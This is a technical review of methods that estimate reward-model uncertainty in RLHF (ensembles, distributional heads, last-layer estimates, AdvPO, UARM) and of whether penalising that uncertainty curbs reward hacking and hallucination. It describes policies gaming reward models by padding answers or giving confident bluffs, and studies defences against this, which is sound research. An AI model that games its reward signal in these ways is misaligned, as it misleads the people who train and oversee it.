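| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | Single, fully trained | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| OPT-350M | LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT-350M | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B | Single, fully trained | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Llama2-7B | LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
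| Llama2-7B | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term made no real difference for the small model and a modest difference for the larger one. All the calibration errors are very high. For comparison, a model that gave every pair a 50% chance and ranked 70% of them correctly would have an error of about 0.20. The figures depend on an unusual rescaling that treated the largest score gap in the test set as 99% confidence, so they are more useful for comparing the rows than as absolute values. They also measure how well calibrated the predicted preferences are, not whether $u$ is large where the scores are wrong.

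In a second test, Zhai and colleagues trained policies against the ensembles without any uncertainty penalty and measured the ensembles' uncertainty, $u$, as the policies moved away from the reference policy. With the ordinary LoRA ensemble, uncertainty rose sharply until the KL divergence reached about 50, and then barely distinguished good answers from those of over-optimised policies. With the diversity term, it rose gradually, which makes it more useful as a warning of over-optimisation.

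The policy experiments used a "gold" reward model, a separate reward model that stands in for human judges. When a 1.3-billion-parameter policy was trained to summarize Reddit posts using only the ensemble's average score, reward hacking still occurred. The average rose while the gold score fell. With the penalty, the gold score no longer fell, in an experiment repeated with four random seeds. The ensemble's own score ended lower than without the penalty, probably because the policy avoided unfamiliar answers, including good ones. UP-RLHF also produced higher gold scores than standard RLHF on summaries and on a question-answering task with Llama2-7B. For Llama2-7B, the adapters had 1.25% as many trainable parameters as the full model.

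The comparison with standard RLHF changed both the reward model and the penalty, but the summarisation experiment isolates the penalty's effect and supports using it. However, these results are from 2024 and come from small models. A gold reward model also predicts preference, so higher gold scores do not show that the answers contained fewer false statements.

### Reward models that predict a spread

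A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores, so it doesn't need an ensemble. In the simplest version, the head outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a bell curve. Other designs predict the score's quantiles. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bayesian variant that represents the score through a sparse set of hidden factors and infers a distribution over them.

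Lou and colleagues trained their Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) on ratings instead of pairwise choices. The ratings came from HelpSteer 2, a dataset that scores each answer on separate attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. URM predicts a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each attribute, and the reward is a weighted sum of the attributes. Training by maximum likelihood adjusts both to make the actual ratings as probable as possible. If ratings for similar answers scatter by about one point, a $\sigma$ near 1 fits best, because a smaller one gives many actual ratings very low probability and a larger one puts too much probability on ratings nobody gave. The sum of the variances therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the team trained three URMs with different random seeds and took the largest gap between any two of their scores.

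URM's best-known result and its uncertainty estimates come from different versions of the model. The version trained by regression scored 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 92.5 for the reward model it started from. The version trained by maximum likelihood scored 91.7 but estimated uncertainty better, so Lou and colleagues used it in their uncertainty experiments.

The team used arithmetic as an example of unfamiliar material. Both the predicted spread and the disagreement among the three URMs were much larger for arithmetic than for familiar prompts. On about 2,000 held-out prompts, the models ranked answers more accurately after the team discarded those with high uncertainty. Penalizing high-uncertainty answers also helped in PPO. Without the penalty, the policy beat its starting model in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and it did better at all three penalty thresholds the team tried.

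The arithmetic result is the most relevant to hallucination, because scoring a sum properly requires knowing the answer. But the experiment compared arithmetic with other material, not wrong sums with right ones. It shows that URM's uncertainty rises on a difficult subject, which would help little in choosing between a true and a false answer to the same question.

Most preference data consists of choices between two answers, without separate ratings. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, showed how to learn a spread from such choices. Their model, PURM, averages the Bradley-Terry probability over all the scores the two answers might have:

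$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int \sigma(z)\;\mathcal{N}\big(z;\,\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2\big)\,dz$$

The $\sigma(z)$ inside the integral is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the predicted standard deviations, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution over the score gap $z$, with its mean listed before its variance. PURM approximates the integral by sampling. Suppose it scores the answer that raters rejected two points above the one they chose. The raters' choice has a probability of 12% with no spread in the scores and about 27% with a standard deviation of 2 on each, so training widens the spread on pairs the model gets wrong. On a pair it gets right by two points, the same spread would lower the probability from 88% to about 73%, so training narrows the spread.

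However, choices only loosely determine the spread of each score. A gap of 1 point between two scores with no spread predicts a 73% preference, and so does a gap of about 1.3 points when each score has a standard deviation of 1. Only patterns across many comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

Sun and colleagues do not use $\sigma$ itself as the uncertainty. They measure how much an answer's bell curve overlaps with those of other answers, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

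$$BC = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\; e^{-d^2/(4v)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two means and $v$ the sum of the two variances. The coefficient is 1 for identical curves and close to 0 for curves that barely overlap. PURM's uncertainty for an answer is its average overlap with a large store of earlier answers. If an answer scores four points above a typical stored one and both have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 0.14. If the new answer's standard deviation is 4 instead, the overlap rises to 0.54.

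Under this measure, an answer with an ordinary score counts as uncertain even if its own spread is small, because its score distribution overlaps heavily with those of the other answers. An answer with an extremely high score and a small spread counts as certain, although successful reward hacking may produce the same pattern.

In one test, PURM was trained with a growing share of the labels reversed. Its uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. An ensemble of five models showed no such pattern, but disagreement among models is not meant to measure label noise. PURM was also more uncertain about mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than about ordinary English chat, while the ensemble's uncertainty was about the same for all of them. Part of PURM's advantage may come from the overlap measure. If a reward model gives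 all unfamiliar answers similar scores, their curves overlap and the uncertainty rises, whatever the predicted spreads are.

PURM ranked 84.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 82.9% for a standard reward model trained on the same data and 84.8% for the average of the five-model ensemble, which took five times as much compute. The team then used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps with PURM and its penalty, 49.1% after 640 steps with the standard reward model, and 50.3% after 896 steps with the best ensemble rule, which used the lowest of the five scores. Penalising $\sigma$ directly worked less well than penalising the overlap, so the overlap was useful in practice despite its flaw.

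### Distance from the training data

It is also possible to estimate uncertainty for a finished reward model without training another one. The last step in computing a score multiplies an embedding $e(x,y)$, the list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer inside the network, by a list of weights. Pretraining on a vast amount of text has shaped the embedding, but the weights come only from the preference data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, reason that the weights will be unreliable for answers whose embeddings look unlike those in the preference data. They first summarise all the training embeddings in one matrix:

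$$M = \lambda I + \sum_{i} e_i e_i^{\top}, \qquad u(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M^{-1}\, e(x,y)}$$

The term $\lambda I$, a small constant times the identity matrix, ensures that $M$ has an inverse. The factor $b$ grows with the chosen confidence level. The result is half the width of a confidence interval around the score, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer.

For example, suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, $\lambda$ is 1, and 99 training answers have the embedding $(1,0)$ while three have $(0,1)$. Then $M$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. A new answer at $(1,0)$ gets an uncertainty of $0.1b$, and one at $(0,1)$ gets $0.5b$ because far fewer training answers have that embedding.

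The calculation adds little work, since $M^{-1}$ needs computing only once. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, each new answer then takes about 17 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of what it takes to run a reward model with seven billion parameters. However, the theorem behind the interval assumes an infinitely wide network, so its guarantee does not apply to real reward models.

This estimate captures only epistemic uncertainty. Once the embeddings are fixed, $M$ does not depend on the labels, so an answer surrounded by training examples gets a narrow interval even if raters disagreed about all of them. The estimate also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. A made-up birthday in a common type of sentence may well lie close to the training data and so get a narrow interval.

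Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a larger gold reward model. As PPO drove the two models' scores apart, the estimated uncertainty rose. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, with roughly the same total size, tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries, and increasing the ensemble to five models did not fix this. The team also trained policies with a simple penalty based on each estimate, this time using human preference data, and GPT-4 and human labellers compared the answers. On dialogue, the policy trained with the last-layer estimate won 39.5% of comparisons with the ensemble policy and lost 31%. On summaries, it won 64% and lost 26%. Zhang and colleagues then used the interval in an adversarial form of policy optimisation, which trains against the most pessimistic weights the interval allows.

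### Which estimates are calibrated?

Most of these experiments compared a new method with baselines set up by its inventors. *RewardUQ* compares four methods more evenly. The first is an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model, and the second is an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single model 20 times, randomly switching off different parts of its last embedding each time. The fourth is a Bayesian version of the last-layer estimate. It builds its matrix from the differences between chosen and rejected answers, so a direction counts as well covered only if the compared answers differed along it. The study did not test mean-and-variance heads such as those in URM and PURM, or train any policies.

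Each method turns its uncertainty into upper and lower bounds on the score. If two answers score 2 and 1, each give or take 0.4, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 73%, with bounds of 55% and 86%. The researchers measured the calibration error of the central prediction and how far the observed preferences fell outside the bounds. Extremely wide bounds would always do well on the second measure, so the researchers also counted how often a method was right or wrong when the two score ranges did not overlap.

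The methods were similarly calibrated. On RewardBench, with the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, every method had a calibration error below 0.1 for its predictions and below 0.01 for its bounds. Across all models and datasets, these errors mostly stayed below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for bounds. The clearest exception was the ensemble of small heads, whose bounds became much less reliable on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

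The researchers tuned the methods behind these figures, searching over settings and favouring those that met calibration limits on a validation set. They multiplied the raw uncertainty by 2 for the small heads and dropout but by 0.5 for the Bayesian estimate, so the raw values are not directly comparable across methods. Anyone who adds one of these estimates to a new reward model would have to test the estimate's calibration again.

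No method was best overall in a ranking that combined accuracy and confidence. The Bayesian last-layer estimate came first in most settings but fell behind the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Estimates built on a frozen model improved considerably when that model had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, while methods that trained the whole network depended less on the starting model. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, so their results may understate how well the frozen-model estimates, which need less compute, can perform.

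## How does reward uncertainty change the policy update?

Most uncertainty-aware methods subtract a penalty from an answer's reward when that reward is uncertain, and leave the rest of RLHF unchanged. Others change the KL penalty, the GRPO advantage or the whole objective.

### Combining an ensemble's scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward:

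$$\bar r \qquad\quad \min_k r_k \qquad\quad \bar r - \lambda s^2$$

The first is the mean score, the second is the lowest score, and the third is the mean minus a penalty, where $s^2$ is the variance across the reward models and $\lambda$ is a weight the developer chooses.

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and answer B gets 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the rules give:

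| Rule | A | B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.6 | B |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.0 | 0.45 | A |

The variance is 0.005 for A and 4.3 for B. With these variances, any $\lambda$ above 0.14 reverses their ranking by mean reward. Coste and colleagues compute the variance by dividing by $K$ instead of $K-1$, which would put B's penalized score at 0.88, still well below A's.

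The choice of rule changes the policy considerably. If answers A and B are equally likely under the reference policy and beta is 1, the best policy under the mean makes B 1.8 times as likely as A. The best policy makes A 4.7 times as likely as B under the variance penalty, and 6.7 times as likely under the minimum.

The mean gives weak protection against reward hacking. If one model in five overrates an answer by ten points, the mean rises by two. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer, and it has no $\lambda$ to tune, but a single model that underrates a good answer can give it a low reward. The variance penalty uses every score, but it penalizes unusually high scores as much as unusually low ones. If all five models give an answer 2, its reward is 2. If one score rises to 7, the mean rises to 3 and the variance to 5, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward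 falls to 0.5.

No rule helps when the models make the same mistake. If all five score a confident bluff 4, the reward is 4 under every rule. Using different random seeds does little to prevent shared mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that, in earlier studies, reward models that differed in name or seed did not reliably differ in the errors that optimisation reached.

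The penalty also cancels if it is the same for every answer to a prompt, because the best policy depends only on differences in reward. Suppose a guess at the county judge's birthday scores 3 and "I don't know" scores 2. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, abstaining gets the higher penalized reward only if the guess's reward variance exceeds that of the abstention by more than 2. If abstentions were rare in the preference data, the reward models might disagree more about "I don't know" than about a fluent guess, and the penalty would discourage abstaining.

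Coste and colleagues judged their policies by a gold reward model's scores and did not measure hallucination.

### One formula for the three rules

The three rules began as rules of thumb, but Hahami and colleagues derived them from a single principle. The researchers replace the reward model's score with a distribution $p(r)$ over the scores an answer might deserve, then ask what single number the policy should receive.

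Their answer uses an imaginary adversary who may replace $p$ with a more pessimistic distribution $Q$ but pays for every departure from $p$:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

The adversary's best choice shifts probability towards low scores exponentially:

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log(Q^*/p) = -r/\beta - \log C$. Averaging this over $Q^*$ and multiplying by beta shows that the adversary's cost is $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r] - \beta\log C$. Adding the expected reward cancels the first term and leaves the effective reward:

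$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For answer B with beta at 1, the adversary puts 69% of the weight on the score of 0 and 25% on the score of 1, whereas the ensemble gave every score 20%. This lowers the expected score from 2.6 to 0.43. The penalty for changing the weights adds 0.81, so the effective reward is 1.24. Answer A stays at 2.0 because its scores are so close together that the adversary gains nothing by shifting weight among them.

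If the possible scores follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula simplifies. The expected value of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is then $e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\beta$ gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, which is why $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the example with $\beta = 1$. The other two rules are limits of the same formula. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for departing from $p$ keeps the adversary close to $p$, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, the term with the lowest score dominates the average, and the effective reward approaches the minimum.

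The variance penalty is only an approximation for non-Gaussian distributions, and a poor one when beta is small. The table gives the reward for answer B. The reward for answer A stays between 1.99 and 2.00 throughout.

| Beta | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2 × beta) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.43 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −8.15 |

At a beta of 0.2, the approximation gives B a reward eight points below the lowest score that any model gave it. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because little can be learned from a handful of scores about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. With few models, the exact formula overstates the reward on average, and when beta is small, one low score determines the result.

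The formula removes the need to tune $\lambda$ only by assuming that the adversary's beta equals the weight of the KL penalty. The two need not be equal, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that they set them equal for simplicity. The resulting $\lambda$ can be very large. Coste and colleagues got good results from reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula would set $\lambda$ at 50, but the best $\lambda$ in their tests of picking the best of many sampled answers was 0.5. A penalty that large would also magnify any error in the estimated variance, so the formula needs well-calibrated estimates. The paper by Hahami and colleagues is purely theoretical, with no trained policies and no measurement of hallucination.

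### Why the opposite sign rewards uncertainty

The same paper derives a second effective reward with the signs reversed:

$$\tilde r = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

This version, which has no adversary, treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is "optimal", after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. It then averages that probability over all the scores the answer might deserve. The exponential curve gets steeper as it rises, so a possible high score raises the average more than an equally likely low score lowers it. Converted back to a reward, the average for a Gaussian is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty adds a bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives answer B a reward of 3.81, and the best policy makes B about six times as likely as A.

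Adding a bonus for uncertainty is reasonable when someone will check the uncertain answer. *Exploration* in reinforcement learning means trying options of unknown value to learn about them, and *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty bonus to encourage it. In each round, its algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy, obtains a new preference between them, refits the reward model and adds the bonus. If the bonus leads the policy to a bad answer, the next comparison can reveal the mistake. Ordinary training against a fixed reward model collects no new comparisons to correct such mistakes, and a bonus would steer the policy towards the answers whose scores are most likely to be wrong.

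### Weighting the KL penalty by variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and apply the uncertainty to the KL penalty. Their method develops one that Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, tested with an ensemble a year earlier. In their variance-aware form of PPO, each answer's KL term is multiplied by the variance of its score:

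$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The aim is to let the policy move freely where the scores are reliable and to keep it near the reference policy where they are not. The paper's main theorem uses a simpler constraint with the same purpose, a limit on the sum of $\sigma^2(\pi-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2$ over all answers. Moving the probability of an answer with variance 4 one percentage point from its reference value adds as much to this sum as moving that of an answer with variance 1 by two points.

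Banerjee and colleagues showed the benefit of accounting for variance in reward estimates with a three-armed bandit, the standard toy problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs. The first option has the lowest true reward but by far the noisiest estimate, so it sometimes looks like the best. The starting policy picks each option a third of the time. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy estimates and computed a new policy from each. Policies that ignored the variance had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for policies that included it.

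Caution helps in this example because the option with the unreliable estimate is also the worst one. If it had been the best, a cautious policy would have been slow to choose it. The theorem is more general and guarantees that variance weighting does not increase the risk of doing worse than the starting policy. But it assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent random noise, so the guarantee does not cover a bias shared by all reward models, such as the lower scores they give to hedged answers.

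Unlike the constraint in the theorem, the training objective also partly penalises uncertainty itself, much as the ensemble rules do. The KL term gives a small bonus to answers the policy has made less likely, and this bonus now grows with their variance. If two answers have equal rewards and each starts at 50%, but one has a variance of 4.3 and the other almost none, the objective is highest when the uncertain answer falls to about 18%.

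Banerjee and colleagues give the best policy as one with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, where $\hat r$ is an answer's estimated reward and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that estimate. They compare this formula to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh return against risk. The formula is exact only if all answers to a prompt have the same variance. If the variances differ, adding ten points to every score changes the policy the formula gives, even though such a shift has no meaning in a Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the differences between scores.

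The team trained 80 policies with standard PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version for each of seven combinations of policy and reward. One combination used GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten heads on a shared 2-billion-parameter model, with a larger reward model supplying the "true" reward. In the other six, a commercial language model gave each answer a range between 1 and 100. The training reward was a random draw from that range, and the true reward was the midpoint of the range. The table shows how often a trained policy did worse than the reference policy.

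| Policy | Source of the reward | Standard PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten-head ensemble | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

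Banerjee and colleagues report all seven differences as statistically significant, but the three smallest seem not to be. With 80 policies per method, a standard one-sided test gives p-values of about 0.19 for the drop from 48% to 41% and 0.24 for each drop from 29% to 24%, while the paper reports 0.03 to 0.04. The other four differences remain significant.

The average reward was statistically the same with both methods, but the variance between training runs was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the variance-aware version. A developer who trains only one policy would therefore be less likely to get a bad one. The size of this reduction depended on how much the uncertainty differed from answer to answer. When the team narrowed the scoring scale from 1–100 to 1–10, which made the uncertainty more uniform across answers, the reduction fell from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8.

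The study did not measure hallucination, and most of its design rules out any conclusion about it. The six language-model rewards were prompted to judge aesthetic value "regardless of factual correctness or usefulness", and answers were limited to 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. In one factual example, however, ten reward models with the same training data and settings gave widely different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. A penalty based on this reward uncertainty would have lowered the reward for a correct answer.

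### UARM: reweighting the advantages in GRPO

In the GRPO example from Pan and colleagues, a dubious score of 20 for a padded answer raised the group mean to 9, so a good answer that scored 8 fell below the mean. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), adds a range to each of the reward model's scores and shrinks the advantage of answers whose range is wide.

The reward model is trained on ratings to predict a set of quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings should fall. The training penalty depends on the direction of the error. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for a prediction one point too low and 0.1 for a prediction one point too high. The prediction with the lowest average penalty is therefore the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The policy receives the predicted median as its score.

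Predicted quantiles can be too narrow or too wide, so UARM corrects them by *conformal calibration*, which checks the ranges against data that the model did not train on. Pan and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data for this. The quantiles divide the scale into blocks, each of which should contain the same share of the ratings. For each held-out answer, UARM counts how many blocks the narrowest run of adjacent blocks needs to include the actual rating. It then picks the number that is enough for 90% of the held-out answers. If that number is eight, the range for any new answer is its narrowest run of eight blocks. The range is therefore wider when the predicted quantiles are more spread out.

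This procedure guarantees that about 90% of ratings will fall inside their ranges, whatever the shape of the distribution. The guarantee holds on average over many answers, but for individual answers it holds only in the limit of unlimited data and accurate quantiles. A more serious limitation is that the new answers must come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that distribution, so the guarantee weakens as the risk of reward hacking grows. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the ranges unreliable and propose recalibrating during training as future work.

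UARM treats the width $w_i$ of each range as noise in the score, with variance $n_i = (w_i/1.645)^2$ for a 90% range. It subtracts the average noise $\bar n$ from the variance $s^2$ of the group's scores to estimate how much of the variation is real, and then scales each advantage:

$$v=\max(0,\;s^2-\bar n)+\zeta, \qquad \tilde A_i = \frac{v}{v+n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group mean, and $\zeta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first fraction is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very noisy one. The conversion from width to noise seems to overestimate the noise. A 90% range on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the middle, so dividing the full width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation, and squaring that gives four times the variance.

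In the four-answer case, suppose the padded answer has a range about 16 points wide and the other three have ranges of about 1.6 points. The padded answer's advantage then drops from 1.66 to about 0.40, so the update encourages padding much less, as intended. But the good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to about −0.22, so the update discourages it slightly more. This happens because UARM still compares the good answer with the unweighted mean of 9, which includes the padded answer's dubious score of 20, and then divides by a smaller estimate of real variation. If the padded answer's range were wider than about 22 points, that estimate would fall to zero and the policy would learn almost nothing from the whole group.

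*Range-GRPO* (2026) points out that UARM can only reweight advantages, not change their signs. It instead compares the ranges of the answers in a group pair by pair, so uncertainty can affect both the sign and the size of an answer's advantage.

Pan and colleagues tested how well UARM predicts ratings on three datasets. They scored each method on the half of the test answers for which its uncertainty was lowest, measuring how much of the variation in ratings its predictions explained (R², where 1 is perfect). UARM scored 0.543 on HelpSteer, 0.794 on UltraFeedback and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings. The best competing results were 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955, and a model that selected answers at random scored 0.357, 0.563 and 0.850. UARM's ranges are therefore useful for identifying reliable scores, although its lead over the best alternatives is small. The comparison is also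 a little uneven, because each method was tested on its own selection of answers.

These results concern only the reward model. Pan and colleagues list less reward hacking and better alignment among their findings in the abstract, but they do not report training a policy with the reweighted advantages. They leave broader tests of online RLHF to future work and did not measure hallucination.

### AdvPO: pessimism about the whole policy

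Zhang and colleagues object that penalising each answer separately is too pessimistic. Their alternative, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), builds on their last-layer estimate. It considers all the last-layer weights $\phi$ within a confidence region around the learned weights $\hat\phi$, and trains the policy to do well under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M\le b}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^\top e(x,y_0)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

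As before, $e(x,y)$ is an answer's embedding and $M$ is the matrix of training embeddings. The matrix makes the region wider where data are scarce, and $b$ is the region's overall size. The $y_0$ are acceptable answers to the same prompts, such as the ones human raters chose, and are unrelated to the reference policy.

The claim of less pessimism comes from the order of two steps. A penalty on each answer first finds the worst plausible weights for that answer and then averages the results, so different answers can be judged by weights that contradict each other. AdvPO averages the answers first and then looks for one set of weights that is worst for the average. Leaving out the $y_0$ for a moment, the two penalties are

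$$b\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[e]\big\|_{M^{-1}} \;\le\; b\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|e\|_{M^{-1}}\big]$$

and the left side, AdvPO's, can never be larger, because the length of an average is never greater than the average of the lengths. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the answer at $(1,0)$ had an uncertainty of $0.1b$ and the one at $(0,1)$ had $0.5b$. If a policy gives each answer half the time, the average of the separate penalties is $0.30b$ and the AdvPO penalty is about $0.25b$. The difference is larger when the answers' embeddings point in opposite directions, since any error in the weights then helps one answer as much as it hurts the other.

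Subtracting the reward of the acceptable answers, $y_0$, reduces the pessimism further. The penalty then depends on the difference between the policy's average embedding and the average embedding of those answers. If the two averages match, the penalty is zero, no matter how uncertain the scores are.

The inner minimisation has an exact solution, so training doesn't require a separate search for the worst weights. Let $g$ be the gap between the two average embeddings. Each answer's reward becomes

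$$\hat\phi^\top e(x,y) - \frac{b}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}}\; e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} g$$

An answer loses reward if it lies in the direction the policy has drifted, especially where training data are scarce, and gains reward if it lies in the opposite direction.

The inequality is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Zhang and colleagues draw. It compares AdvPO with penalising each answer separately, using the same confidence region and the same $b$. The ensemble methods they criticise subtract a variance multiplied by a tunable $\lambda$, so a small enough $\lambda$ can make the penalty as small as desired. A smaller penalty also isn't necessarily better. Experiments have to determine whether AdvPO's penalty is about the right size, and the team had to choose $b^2$ from four values by watching validation rewards and the growth of uncertainty during training.

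In tests with a gold reward model, AdvPO largely avoided the reward hacking that occurred with standard PPO. The team then trained 7-billion-parameter policies on human preference data and compared their responses to 200 dialogue prompts and their summaries of 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. Where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

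| AdvPO against | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with acceptable answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Separate last-layer penalty on each answer | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Three-model ensemble penalty | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without acceptable answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

AdvPO won more often than it lost against every alternative. The comparison in the third row is the closest to a test of the argument about pessimism, since both methods use the same uncertainty estimate. But AdvPO also had the acceptable answers, which account for much of its success on summaries. Its margin over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO has them too, and AdvPO without them loses heavily to the full method. Comparing AdvPO without the acceptable answers to the separate penalty would have isolated the effect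 of averaging first, but Zhang and colleagues did not report that comparison.

Truthfulness played a limited part in these judgements. The human raters on dialogue were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, with a truthful answer defined as accurate and free of factual errors. However, they saw only the pairs that GPT-4 had not settled, and GPT-4 was instructed to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, with no mention of factual accuracy. The study did not score hallucination separately, so a win for AdvPO could reflect a more accurate, more relevant or better-written answer.

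## Does penalising reward uncertainty reduce hallucination?

In small experiments, penalising reward uncertainty often reduces reward hacking, but there is very little evidence about its effect on hallucination. The studies mostly report the score from a larger "gold" reward model, the share of comparisons a policy wins, or how well the reward models predict human choices. All of these measures can improve without the policy stating fewer falsehoods.

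Reducing reward hacking would reduce hallucination if the hacking took the form of false statements. Suppose a reward model overrates answers with many specific details, and the policy learns to invent some. An uncertainty penalty would discourage this only if the reward models disagreed more about the invented details than about the truthful alternatives, and they may well not. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination under RLHF, treats it as widely recognised that reward models often prefer polished, confident answers that are wrong.

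Much reward hacking also has little to do with factual accuracy. A policy that pads its answers or turns them all into bullet points may still be accurate, and correcting its style would not correct its factual errors.

### Coste and colleagues: a simulated human judge

The early positive result comes from Coste and colleagues, whose rules for combining scores (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty) most later studies adopted. In their experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters and compared pairs of answers to about 46,000 instructions. The team used these comparisons to train ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which shared the same training data but had different random seeds. The main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. Because human raters often disagree, the team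 also ran a version with a quarter of the labels reversed.

The first test used best-of-*n* sampling instead of reinforcement learning. The policy generates *n* answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With *n* as high as 12,500, even a rare answer that the reward model scores too highly is likely to turn up. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. (The paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70%.) With the minimum or the variance penalty, the gold score never fell as *n* grew. With the plain mean, it did fall when the labels were noisy, so in this setting the conservative methods had a benefit beyond that of averaging.

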